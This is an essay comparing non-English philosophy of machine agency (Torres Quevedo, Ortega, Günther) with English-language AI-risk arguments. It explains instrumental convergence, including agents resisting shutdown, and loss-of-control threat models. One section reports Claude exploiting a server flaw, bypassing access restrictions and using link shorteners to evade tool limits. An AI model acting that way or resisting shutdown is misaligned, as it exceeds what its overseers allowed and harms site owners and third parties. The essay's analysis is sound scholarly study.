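# Machine Agency and AI Risk in Philosophy Written Outside English

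## The questions, the English-language arguments and the test for a missing idea

Machine agency is a machine's capacity to pursue goals by choosing among actions, whether or not the machine is conscious. AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause grave harm, up to loss of human control over them or human extinction. Philosophers and engineers have written about both for more than a century, and much of that writing is not in English. In 1914, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo set out a theory of machines that choose between courses of action. Authors writing in German, French, Russian, Polish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese later developed their own arguments, some of which have never appeared in English.

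The field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems' behaviour and goals fit what people intend or value, developed mostly in English. Its literature consists of papers, books and forum posts that people in many countries write in English. Finding out whether the field has missed ideas because they appeared in other languages requires comparing those ideas with a list of the arguments that English readers already have, using a rule for deciding when an idea is missing from the list.

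### Acting, being a subject and being dangerous

In much of this writing, authors conflate three questions: whether a machine can act, whether it can be a subject (a being with experiences or a point of view of its own), and whether it can become dangerous. They often answer one and assume they have answered the others.

A machine needs to do little to count as acting. A program that plays draughts acts in a thin sense, because it picks moves in order to win. Being a subject requires more, and few people would suppose that the program minds losing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) deliberately moved away from the question of what goes on inside a machine. He replaced "can machines think?" with the imitation game, which tests whether a computer's answers can fool an interrogator into taking it for a person. Passing the test shows what a machine can do, but leaves open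 whether it experiences anything. It also leaves open the machine's moral status (whether it matters morally for its own sake), which most philosophers tie to experience.

A machine does not need to be a subject, with an inner life of its own, to be dangerous. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the idea of robots that resent their low status to science fiction. It thought the more likely danger was that an AI would compete with people for scarce resources they need to live. If that is right, proving that no machine can have an inner life would not reduce the danger. A machine could also have experiences and be harmless. A German treatise on whether a machine can say "I" and an English paper on whether a machine would resist shutdown may therefore both be correct and have no bearing on each other.

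### The arguments in English

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the plainest of the warnings in 1951. He said that if a machine can think, it might think better than people do, and asked where that would leave them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture that is sceptical about most such warnings, quotes his view that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still cut the power at strategic moments. In another text from about the same time, Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control, as they do in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. His tone is dry, with a joke about intellectuals who fear for their jobs, and scholars still discuss how to read the remark, as in the article *Irony with a Point*. Turing based his argument only on the machines' ability and did not discuss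 what they would want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He reasoned that people can set a good enough machine to design a better one, which can design a better one again, leading to an "explosion" after which machines do all the scientific and technical work. This could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the version that most people cite, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The 1965 paper goes back to talks of October 1962 and January 1963, according to Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*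 reproduces.

Norbert Wiener had a different worry, which applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. He had founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, which rests on the idea of feedback: a system acts, senses the result and corrects itself. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in. Draughts programs could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. People might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but they could easily understand it too late, because the machine works faster than they do. An operator with a working off switch but no timely information is like a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because of missing signals about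 where the limbs are.

Wiener also raised the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped months earlier. A machine that learns to win a war game may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the scoring rules leave out what the country cares about. Magic in the old tales is just as literal, as the sorcerer's apprentice finds when the enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they need to make certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". On this account, harm requires both a badly stated purpose and a correction that comes too late. Wiener also made a point about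 slavery that would fit in recent alignment research, which is that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis answers the comforting objection to Wiener's cases that a really intelligent machine would see that nobody wants that many bottles. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in almost every field, could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

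Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, because a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Many philosophers in the tradition of Kant mean more than planning by "reason". They therefore do not refute Bostrom by pointing out that a merely calculating machine is not fully rational. They would have to show that a machine without this richer kind of reason could not become powerful. The thesis is also weaker than its reputation, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, not how easy any of them is to build.

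The other half of the paper is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom credits in large part to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. An agent with nearly any goal that reaches into the future can do more for that goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because an agent with a different goal would stop working for this one. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with nearly everything, so it has reasons to want them too. These reasons can apply even when the goal is modest. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check its count, if it lost nothing it cared about by checking. Bostrom adds that an agent that faces strong rivals, or lacks easy ways to expand,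 may not benefit from acquiring more.

Wilks, who had spent a career in AI research, thought the fixed goals were arbitrary. He argued that people change their final goals as circumstances change, and asked why a superintelligence would keep its goals when it could by definition override anything its programmers had fixed. He complained that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) never explains this. The 2012 paper does, with the argument about keeping one's present goal, and it lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it. A narrower objection remains, because the argument applies only to agents that start with definite final goals, and Wilks doubted that AI built on machine learning would be much like that.

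The most recent of the main arguments does not require a single powerful agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. Each time a company or a ministry hands a task to a cheaper and better AI, that dependence on people shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. The loss of human influence in one system also spreads to others, as when firms turn economic power into political influence. Even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues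 think could lead to human extinction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story has almost no politics in it. All its feedback loops make things worse, and hardly anybody strikes, riots or legislates to any effect. Many people have done so in the history of technology, and Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered that each possible defence depends on another institution under the same pressure. Jedlička's criticism stands on this point, because their answer gives a reason to expect resistance to be hard but doesn't show that it would fail.

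### What AI systems do in December 2026

Several of the older non-English texts depend on a claim that a machine cannot discover anything or cannot depart from its instructions. Two events from the autumn of 2026 show how outdated such claims are.

On 2 December Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have well-defined lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, every well-behaved rule for moving points around) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. In the 1980s mathematicians built operators with no such subspace on a broader class of spaces, but the Hilbert case stayed open. An internal Claude model constructed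 such an operator on a Hilbert space, proving that the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal proof passed three separate proof-checking programs after an independent rebuild. The paper is five pages long. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"; Antipov, 2026) reported the result in Russian a day later.

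The other event is less flattering. On 9 October, Anthropic admitted in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site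 Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The first of the three questions now has a fairly clear answer, because a system that meets an obstacle and finds another way round it is choosing among actions in pursuit of an end. Neither event bears much on whether Claude is a subject. The model in these cases also did not try to preserve itself or gather resources for later, which are the behaviours instrumental convergence would lead one to look for. An older author's claim that no machine could find a new proof is now false, but it is interesting how much of the author's argument stands without it.

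### Which works are in scope

This comparison classifies a work by the language in which its argument first appeared, whatever the author's nationality. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague and Petr Jedlička at the Czech Academy of Sciences, but both wrote the papers above in English, so any alignment researcher can read them. English-language articles on Confucian or Buddhist ethics and AI also count as English-language work. They belong to a separate dispute over how many moral traditions alignment research should draw on. This comparison concerns a more basic barrier, which is that a reader who doesn't know Portuguese can't read a Portuguese book to find out what it argues. Some authors, such as Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher who emigrated to the United States, published in English and another language, so each of their arguments has to be dated separately.

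The survey covers work in Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Russian, Polish, Japanese and Chinese. It leaves out Korean, Arabic, Hindi and many other languages. These omissions reflect the limits of the survey, and philosophers have probably written about machines in those languages too.

### Four kinds of reception

Suppose a philosopher in São Paulo published an essay in Portuguese in 1975, arguing that any machine with a lasting goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If the essay has no English version, the argument is *untranslated*. If an English version came out in 1990 but alignment researchers did not use it, the argument is *translated but unused*. If Omohundro and Bostrom arrived at the same reasoning without having heard of the essay, authors writing in English have *restated it independently*. If an alignment paper cites the essay and builds on it, the field has *taken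 it up*.

An argument that was never translated may still have been restated in English. The restatement then matters more than the missing translation, because researchers now have the idea, even though the philosopher who made the argument first has lost the credit and the field may have lost some decades. An idea is missing only when alignment researchers have not used it and no one writing in English has reached the same conclusion by the same steps. The steps have to match because different arguments can share a theme. Butler, Turing and Good all imagined machines that outgrow their makers, but only Good explained how one machine would lead to the next. The test is therefore to find each foreign argument's counterpart, the closest argument made independently in English, and compare the dates.

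The method's weak point is that it relies on citations to show who knew what. English-language philosophers seldom cite work in other languages, but an author can know an idea without citing it. For example, Wiener's best-known image, the sorcerer's apprentice, comes from a German poem that Goethe wrote in 1797, which goes back to a Greek tale by Lucian. Wiener calls it a fable that everyone knows and mentions neither writer, so a search for citations of Goethe would miss the connection. Ideas also spread through lectures, conversation and films, and forum posts often have no references.

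Translations are also easy to overlook. The first page of *The Superintelligent Will* links to a Portuguese version, a single file in a web archive. A similar translation from Portuguese into English could be online for years without appearing in a library catalogue.

A missing citation is not always due to a language barrier, since researchers also overlook work in their own language. Wilks complained that *Superintelligence* left out a substantial literature on AI and ethics, and most of the works Wilks had in mind were in English.

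Saying that two writers reached an idea "independently" is a similar guess. Turing and Wiener both mention Butler, so any agreement between their warnings may come from him. The texts give better evidence than the footnotes. An odd example or peculiar term that appears in both languages suggests contact. If two arguments reach the same conclusion but use entirely different examples, they probably developed separately.

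## Spanish beginnings, Torres Quevedo and Ortega y Gasset, 1914 to 1939

Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852–1936) was a Spanish civil engineer whose cable car still crosses the Niagara river. His work on machines that choose began with a remote control, the telekino, for which he sought a patent in 1902. The number of radio pulses it received determined the manoeuvre. González de Posada and González Redondo (2005), in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)*, note that it also stopped the motor if no signal arrived for a set time. This cutoff worked without an operator's decision, whereas Wiener later worried about operators who have an off switch but find out too late that they should use it.

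### A science of automata

*Ensayos sobre Automática* ("Essays on Automatics") came out in January 1914, in the Madrid Academy of Sciences' volume for 1913. It starts from the ordinary meaning of "automaton", a clockwork figure that looks like a person or an animal and repeats the same movements whatever happens around it. Torres cared more about automata that imitate people's actions than about those that imitate their gestures. His examples include a balance that weighs coins and picks out those of legal weight, and a torpedo that steers itself. Garrido (2003) quotes them at length in *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo*.

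Torres divided such machines by how circumstances affect them. In the torpedo, circumstances act continuously. A pendulum responds to tilt, a movable wall between the water and a chamber of compressed air responds to depth, and fixed linkages connect both to the rudder. Engineers had a theory of fixed linkages but none for machines that must suddenly change their linkages when circumstances require it, so Torres proposed a new branch of the theory of machines, automatics, to supply one.

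Torres defined automatics as the study of how to build automata with a more or less complicated *vida de relación*, a term from physiology for how an animal senses its surroundings and responds to them. Such an automaton needs senses (thermometers and compasses, for example), limbs (any apparatus that carries out operations) and a supply of energy. Above all it needs discernment (*discernimiento*), which Torres considered the main object of the new science. At each moment the machine must command the right operation for the impressions it is receiving and sometimes for those it received earlier. Discernment in this sense is a relation between circumstances and acts, and a machine can have it without experiencing anything.

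Torres wrote that most people at the time believed machines could take over a worker's manual operations but never those that require mental faculties. He set out to prove theoretically that one can always build an automaton whose every act depends on certain circumstances, according to rules the builder can choose arbitrarily.

His method used switches and electromagnets. If three circumstances matter and each can take four values, three switches with four positions each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint positions. The builder can wire each joint position to an electromagnet that triggers the act the rules prescribe. Any finite table of rules can be made into a machine this way. Torres also gave a detailed design for a calculator that computes *a* × (*y* − *z*)² and prints the result without help. It has to compare quantities and proceed differently depending on the outcome, and he pointed out that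 it acts like an intelligent being at the moment when it has to choose a path.

### The answer to Descartes

René Descartes had argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that nobody could mistake a machine for a person for long. A machine might utter words, but it could not arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. It also could not act well in every situation, because reason is an instrument that works everywhere, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does.

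Torres replied by imagining a larger switchboard, with thousands or millions of switches, each with a position for every letter, digit and punctuation mark. Setting the switches would spell out a question. Each possible question would correspond to one combination of switch positions, which would activate its own electromagnet and start a phonograph carrying the answer. Such an automaton could discuss anything there is to know. Torres thought Descartes was wrong to suppose that the automaton would have to reason in order to answer reasonably, since its builder could do the thinking beforehand. He admitted that preparing every answer would not be easy, but thought it would not be much harder than building an artificial monkey good enough for naturalists to classify as a living species.

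That comparison makes the machine seem far more feasible than it is. With 40 signs and questions of only 100 characters, it would need 40¹⁰⁰ electromagnets, or about 10¹⁶⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Descartes had called his universal machine "morally" impossible, meaning impossible for practical purposes, so Torres refuted a stronger claim than Descartes had made. He did establish that sensible answers don't prove reasoning at the moment of answering, and this holds whether or not anyone could build the machine.

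Garrido sees the passage as anticipating the Chinese room, the American philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of 1980. Garrido describes the room as holding a person who looks up numbered questions and copies out the matching answers, but in Searle's version the person follows rules for manipulating symbols. The closer English-language counterpart is a machine with a stored response to every possible input, which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described in 1956 as a difficulty for Turing's test and the philosopher Ned Block developed in 1981. All of them took the example to show that good answers do not prove thought. Torres welcomed this conclusion because it meant that an engineer could build a machine that gave good answers without making it think.

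Garrido's contrast between Torres and Turing is better supported. Turing's model was meant to simulate human thought, while Torres wanted to simulate human action and so gave his automaton senses and limbs from the start. In the terms used here, Torres had a theory of machine agency but not of the machine as a subject.

### The chess machine

The *Ensayos* never mention the chess machine that made Torres famous as a builder of automata. *En torno al «Astra-Torres XIV», el «autómata ajedrecista» y los Ensayos* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2013) reports that he had already shown it in public on 16 June 1913, at a congress of the Spanish Association for the Advancement of Science. It played one ending, with a white king and rook against a black king. A person moved the black king, electrical contacts detected its position, and the machine moved a white piece in reply, until it gave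 checkmate. Unlike earlier chess "automata", it worked without a hidden human player.

A chessboard's files are its columns, lettered a to h, and its ranks are its rows, numbered 1 to 8. McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, reconstructs the rules roughly as follows, with the machine using the first one that applies.

1. Files a to c form one zone and files f to h another. If the black king is in the same zone as the rook, move the rook to the far side of the board.
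2. If the rook is more than one rank from the black king, move it one rank closer.
3. If the kings are more than two ranks apart, move the white king one rank closer.
4. If the kings are exactly two ranks apart, count the files between them.
   - If the number is odd, move the rook one file sideways, as a waiting move.
   - If it is even but not zero, move the white king one file towards the black king.
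   - If it is zero, advance the rook one rank, giving check.

An online article, also called *El Ajedrecista*, includes a sample game that uses every rule within eight moves. The game starts with the white king on f2, the rook on a4 and the black king on b6.

| Move | What the machine finds | What it plays | Black king's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black king in the rook's zone | Rook to h4 | c5 |
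| 2 | Kings three ranks apart | King to f3 | d5 |
| 3 | Kings two ranks and two files apart | King to e3 | d6 |
| 4 | Rook two ranks from the black king | Rook to h5 | c6 |
| 5 | Kings three ranks apart | King to e4 | d6 |
| 6 | Kings two ranks and one file apart | Rook to g5 | c6 |
| 7 | Kings two ranks and two files apart | King to d4 | d6 |
| 8 | Kings two ranks apart on the same file | Rook to g6, check | d7 |

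The eighth move shows why the recipe works. The rook now controls the whole sixth rank, and the white king on d4 guards the three squares on the fifth rank that the black king could otherwise reach, so Black can only retreat. Repeating the manoeuvre pushes the black king to the edge of the board, where the last check is mate. In this game, that happens on move 21.

The recipe plays chess poorly. From the position McShane tried, it took 20 moves to reach mate, while a modern program could force it in 11. *El Ajedrecista* adds that the machine can exceed the fifty moves after which the laws of chess allow a player to claim a draw. The Chessprogramming wiki says the machine always won in fewer than fifty. The two claims may be compatible, because the wiki describes a machine whose white pieces always started on the same two squares.

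When Torres showed his chess player in Paris in 1914, he said that people now accepted that an automaton could have something like sense organs, but still refused to believe that it could have anything like a brain and work out what to do from the circumstances. He had already argued that it could, and he thought the chess player supplied the missing demonstration. He did not say that the machine thought. According to *Scientific American*'s 1915 account, quoted in Randell's *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (1982), his view was that "the limits within which thought is really necessary need to be better defined".

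In his reply to Descartes, Torres seems to concede the obvious objection that he made all the choices himself when he fixed the rules. The objection applies less to the chess machine than to the talking one, because the chess machine could respond correctly to a position he had never pictured. Its three pieces can stand on the board in nearly 250,000 ways (many of them illegal), and rather than work out a move for each, Torres found six cases that cover whatever comes up in play. Designers can therefore leave particular decisions to a machine even when they have written every rule.

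They still have to find the rules, and nothing in the *Ensayos* or the chess machine shows that a machine could do that. The chess machine could not improve its play, notice that its rules were slow or take up a different aim. Wiener's warnings start from programs that learn, whose behavior their makers can no longer predict. The workarounds that Anthropic reported in October 2026 differ even more from what Torres described, since nobody had written a rule telling Claude to use a link-shortening service to get past a limit on its tools.

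### How Torres reached English readers

The *Ensayos* appeared in French in the *Revue Générale des Sciences* in November 1915. That same month, the *Scientific American* article outlined the argument in English. The full essay is available in English as "Essays on Automatics" (Torres y Quevedo 1982), in the 1982 edition of Randell's anthology *The Origins of Digital Computers* (Springer, Berlin), which was first published in 1973.

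In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener discussed whether anyone could build a chess-playing machine, evidently unaware that Torres had built one that played a single endgame more than thirty years earlier. The Spanish mathematician Pedro Puig Adam pointed this out in 1953. Torres's son Gonzalo demonstrated the second version of the machine to Wiener in Paris in 1951. By then cybernetics had its own account of purposeful machines, which Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had published in 1943. Randell concludes that Torres's work had "little discernible effect" on the development of the modern computer.

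Torres's ideas also appear in English. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is very close to Torres's automaton with senses and limbs. Alignment researchers learned the idea from books like that one. Torres's essay has been translated but is not used, and others made its main arguments independently.

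### Ortega on not knowing what to want

Torres's machines got their purposes from the people who built them. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset (1883–1955) asked how people come to have purposes. He lectured on the question in 1933, and in 1935 he sent his notes to the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Nación*, where he introduced them as an attempt to answer the question "What is technique?" The notes became the book *Meditación de la técnica* in 1939. The Spanish word *técnica* covers both technology and the skill of using it.

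Ortega started from a difference between people and other animals. An animal fits its surroundings and spends its life meeting the needs they impose. People fit the world only partly, and they change it so that those needs weigh on them less. A fire or a store of grain saves effort that people can then use for something else. The article *Significación humana de la técnica en Ortega* ("The human significance of technique in Ortega") quotes his view that the mission of technique is to free people to be themselves.

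Ortega held that nature does not determine who a person is to be. Each person has to invent a life, which he called a vital programme, and then bring it about, so human existence is almost an engineering problem. An English gentleman and a Buddhist ascetic have different programmes and therefore need different techniques. Technique can carry out a programme, but inventing one takes a creative desire for something that doesn't exist yet. Ortega thought such desire much harder than people suppose. His example is the newly rich man, who can buy anything but finds that he has no wishes of his own. He adopts the wishes that prevail around him, in effect letting other people decide what he wants.

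Ortega believed that modern technology was putting whole societies in this position. The limits of a craftsman's trade had once determined much of what he would do. In a passage that Raúl Garcés Noblecía quotes, Ortega argues that people who can in principle be anything imaginable no longer know what they are. He thought the basic illness of the age might be a "crisis of desires", which made its fabulous technical powers seem useless.

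This is hard to test as a diagnosis of Europe in the 1930s. Rich people plainly want many things. Ortega could answer that they have borrowed those wants, but everyone learns some wants from other people, so he would need a way to tell a borrowed want from one's own. The conceptual point does not depend on the diagnosis, because a person can be able to satisfy any wish and still have none.

Alignment assumes that people intend or value something. For most of the dangers in the English-language arguments, a few basic wants are enough. Wiener's factory owner knew that he did not want to go bankrupt, and people can want to avoid being killed without having a plan for their lives. Ortega's problem arises later, when an AI could give people nearly anything and they have to tell it what to do.

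In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made the best-known proposal for that case, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The proposal allows for people who do not yet know what they want, but it assumes an AI could find the answer by calculation. If Ortega is right, people have to invent the answer, and there may be nothing definite to find. An AI that chose a way of life for them would be doing what the newly rich man's neighbours do for him.

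Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that the AI might also predict what people would invent. This works only if people would invent much the same thing whatever the AI assumed about how they invent. A better reply is that the AI should leave the question open and protect people's ability to settle it for themselves. That is a coherent aim for alignment, but it replaces the aim of satisfying wants people already have.

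Ortega's argument has been available in English since 1941, when Norton in New York published Helene Weyl's translation, "Man the Technician", in the collection *Toward a Philosophy of History*. The nearest English counterpart predates his lectures. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people freed from economic need would find it hard to use their freedom, because habit and instinct had fitted them for the struggle to subsist. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life a purpose once machines could do everything better, and writes largely about effort losing its point. Neither relies on Ortega's claim that people must invent their desires and can fail to do so.

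Philosophers writing in Spanish still work with that step of the argument, but alignment researchers appear not to have used it. Language alone cannot explain the neglect, since the English translation came out nineteen years before Wiener's paper on machines with the wrong purpose.

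## Gotthard Günther on whether a machine can be a subject, 1952 to 1979

The German philosopher Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) took up a question Torres had not asked, whether a machine could experience anything. He concluded that a machine might be conscious but could never have a self. Günther had written his doctoral thesis on Hegel's logic. The Nazis had barred his Jewish wife from her profession, and in 1937 he followed her into exile. In 1940 they reached the United States, where he wrote for science-fiction magazines and corresponded with the logician Kurt Gödel. From 1961 to 1972 he held a research post at the University of Illinois's Biological Computer Laboratory, a centre of cybernetics.

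His main book on machines, *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines", 1957), grew out of a lecture he gave in Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56. He doubled its length in 1963, and in 2002 his editors added a later paper on knowing and willing.

### Two kinds of machine

Günther described a new kind of machine in 1952, in an afterword to the German translation of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. A classical machine is modeled on the human arm and does physical work by moving its parts. In this respect a Rolls-Royce is no different from a log used as a roller. The new kind, the "second machine," is modeled on the brain and supplies information that can steer a classical machine. The online collection *Homunkulus versus ROBOT* (2013) reprints the afterword with two of his other essays.

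Günther's example is driving in traffic. The rule is to go when the light is green, but the junction may still be full of cars, and the driver has to work out from the rule and the scene that it is time to brake. Günther thought the computers of his day only transformed information that people had given them. He wrote that a machine that produced its own information would need consciousness and was still a distant ideal. Driverless cars now handle such junctions, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious, so this step of the argument looks wrong.

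In "Seele und Maschine" ("Soul and Machine", 1955) Günther argued that spontaneity does not separate people from machines either. He used a calculation from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A person who switched to a new pattern of behaviour ten times a second, day and night for seventy years, without ever repeating one, would go through about 22 billion patterns. As with Torres's switches, the combinations multiply quickly, so thirty-five two-position switches give 34 billion, more than the person would need.

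The same essay describes John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself from a stored description. If the description leaves some choices to chance, each generation will differ from the last. Günther expected that people would eventually face machines that nobody had built, fully understood or, strictly speaking, designed. He wrote this four years before Good wrote about machines designing better machines, though Günther's machines vary at random and need not improve. He thought the prospect undermined the belief that makers understand what they make, and did not treat it as a danger.

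### Why a machine could not have a self

Günther distinguished consciousness from self-consciousness. People coming round from an anaesthetic, for example, can be aware of their surroundings before they are aware of themselves. He thought that newborn babies and animals were conscious in this simpler way, and he saw no logical reason why a machine could not be. A conscious machine would need three systems: one to carry out the mental functions, one to join them into a unit, and one, using a different logic, to reinterpret the results and feed them back. The functions alone would not be enough, just as the Trojan horse did not become conscious by having conscious Greeks inside it. In these essays Günther did not consider whether a conscious machine might suffer, a question that later became a central concern of the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

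His proof that no machine can have a self borrows from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown that defining truth for a rich enough language takes an even richer one, a metalanguage. Günther reasoned as follows:

1. To design a mechanical brain, an engineer has to describe it in a metalanguage of the language in which it thinks.
2. A language with words like "I" and "self" is already of the highest order, so it has no metalanguage.
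3. Nobody can therefore design a brain that thinks in such a language, and a brain that cannot form the concept of a self does not have one.

The nearest argument in English is probably *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), in which the British philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mind.

The first step of Günther's proof is the weak one, because Tarski's result limits what people can define, not what they can build. Simple rules can produce a system that does things nobody could have specified beforehand, and three years later Günther described machines that develop beyond what their makers understand. Engineers did not write a definition of "I" for today's language models, which learned to use the word from text. The models may not know what the word means, but his proof cannot establish whether they do.

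### A logic with room for other people

Günther believed that ordinary logic could not describe conscious machines because it has no place for more than one subject. In his view, its two values, true and false, correspond to a world divided into objects and the mind that thinks about them. Anyone who thinks correctly thinks the same thing, so it makes no difference whose mind it is.

Real people do not fit this scheme. Anna sees Ben as part of the world, like the table between them, but unlike the table, Ben also sees Anna as part of the world. He is therefore neither an object like the table nor the subject that Anna knows from within. Kronthaler (2014), in *anmerkungen zu . . . »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen«*, points to a political side of this. If all subjects were alike, people could learn what others are like by looking into themselves. According to Kronthaler, utopians have always done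 this and found in their own hearts the rules for how everyone else should live.

Günther's remedy was to add values to two-valued logic. Around 1920, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had introduced a third value between true and false for statements about the future that are not yet either. In Günther's system, by contrast, any two of the three values form a complete two-valued logic, and the remaining value lies outside it. In *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations* (1962), he used this structure to define an operation he called transjunction, which ordinary logic lacks.

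The table compares one version of it with "and" and "or". Where 1 stands for true and 2 for false, "and" always gives the higher number and "or" the lower.

| Values of the two statements | "And" | "Or" | Transjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When two statements have different values, "and" and "or" each pick one of them. Transjunction rejects the choice and gives the third value. A judge who has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty does something similar by ruling that the court has no jurisdiction. The ruling rejects the choice between the two verdicts and is not a verdict halfway between them. Günther saw the ability to reject a choice as the mark of a subject, which can step back from the alternatives its surroundings present.

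In 1962 the German philosopher Hermann Schmitz disputed Günther's view that the difference between "I" and "you" matters to a logical calculus. Hans Lenk, a philosopher of technology, harshly criticized the book in 1971. The editors of the online edition attributed Lenk's review to the backwardness of German academic philosophy.

There are good reasons to doubt this, however. A programmer can code each of the three values as a pair of binary digits, which makes transjunction an ordinary two-valued function that any computer can calculate. Swapping any two of the numbers throughout the table also leaves transjunction's column unchanged, so only Günther's philosophical reading, and not the column itself, determines which value belongs to a subject and which to an object.

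Other philosophers have described many subjects using only two truth values. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave each person a separate "knows that" operator, so one can write that Anna knows that Ben does not know something. Günther could have answered that this describes Anna and Ben from outside and leaves out what it is for Anna to be "I". The American philosopher David Lewis addressed that problem in 1979 by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis analysed the knowledge they lack without adding any truth values. Günther was right that a complete description of the world from outside leaves something out, but expressing this does not require a new logic.

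Alignment researchers have met a related problem. Standard theories of rational agents place the agent outside the world it reasons about. In 2018, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described what changes when the agent is part of that world, under the name "embedded agency". They apparently did not know of Günther's work, and they use ordinary mathematics.

### What remains to people

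In 1952 Günther wrote that machines would never take over human creativity. That is hard to maintain in any ordinary sense of the word after December 2026, when Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. Günther's argument in the 1955 essay is better because it does not depend on any particular ability. He argued that whatever people can build into a machine was never their real self. He thought that when a machine takes over calculation, people stop identifying themselves with calculating and discover a deeper layer of their minds. Critics complained that machines rob people of their souls. Günther replied that people only grow richer by handing things over to machines, because their inner life is bottomless.

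No machine could refute the claim about the real self, because any ability a machine acquires is then judged never to have been essential. The American computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar point around 1970, when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The claim that people grow richer can be tested, but it doesn't follow from the rest, because someone who no longer has to calculate may get worse at arithmetic without discovering a deeper self.

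In the Russian article *«Сознание машин» (1957, 1963) Готтхарда Гюнтера и новая технократическая парадигма в Германии* ("Gotthard Günther's 'Consciousness of Machines' and the new technocratic paradigm in Germany"), Mikhailovsky (2024) concludes that Günther saw no existential threat in technology as such, because mechanisation can never reach self-consciousness. However, a machine can be dangerous without having a self. Günther is less complacent in Kronthaler's account, where he thinks that people will have to create a different technology, one that adapts to them, in order to remain its masters.
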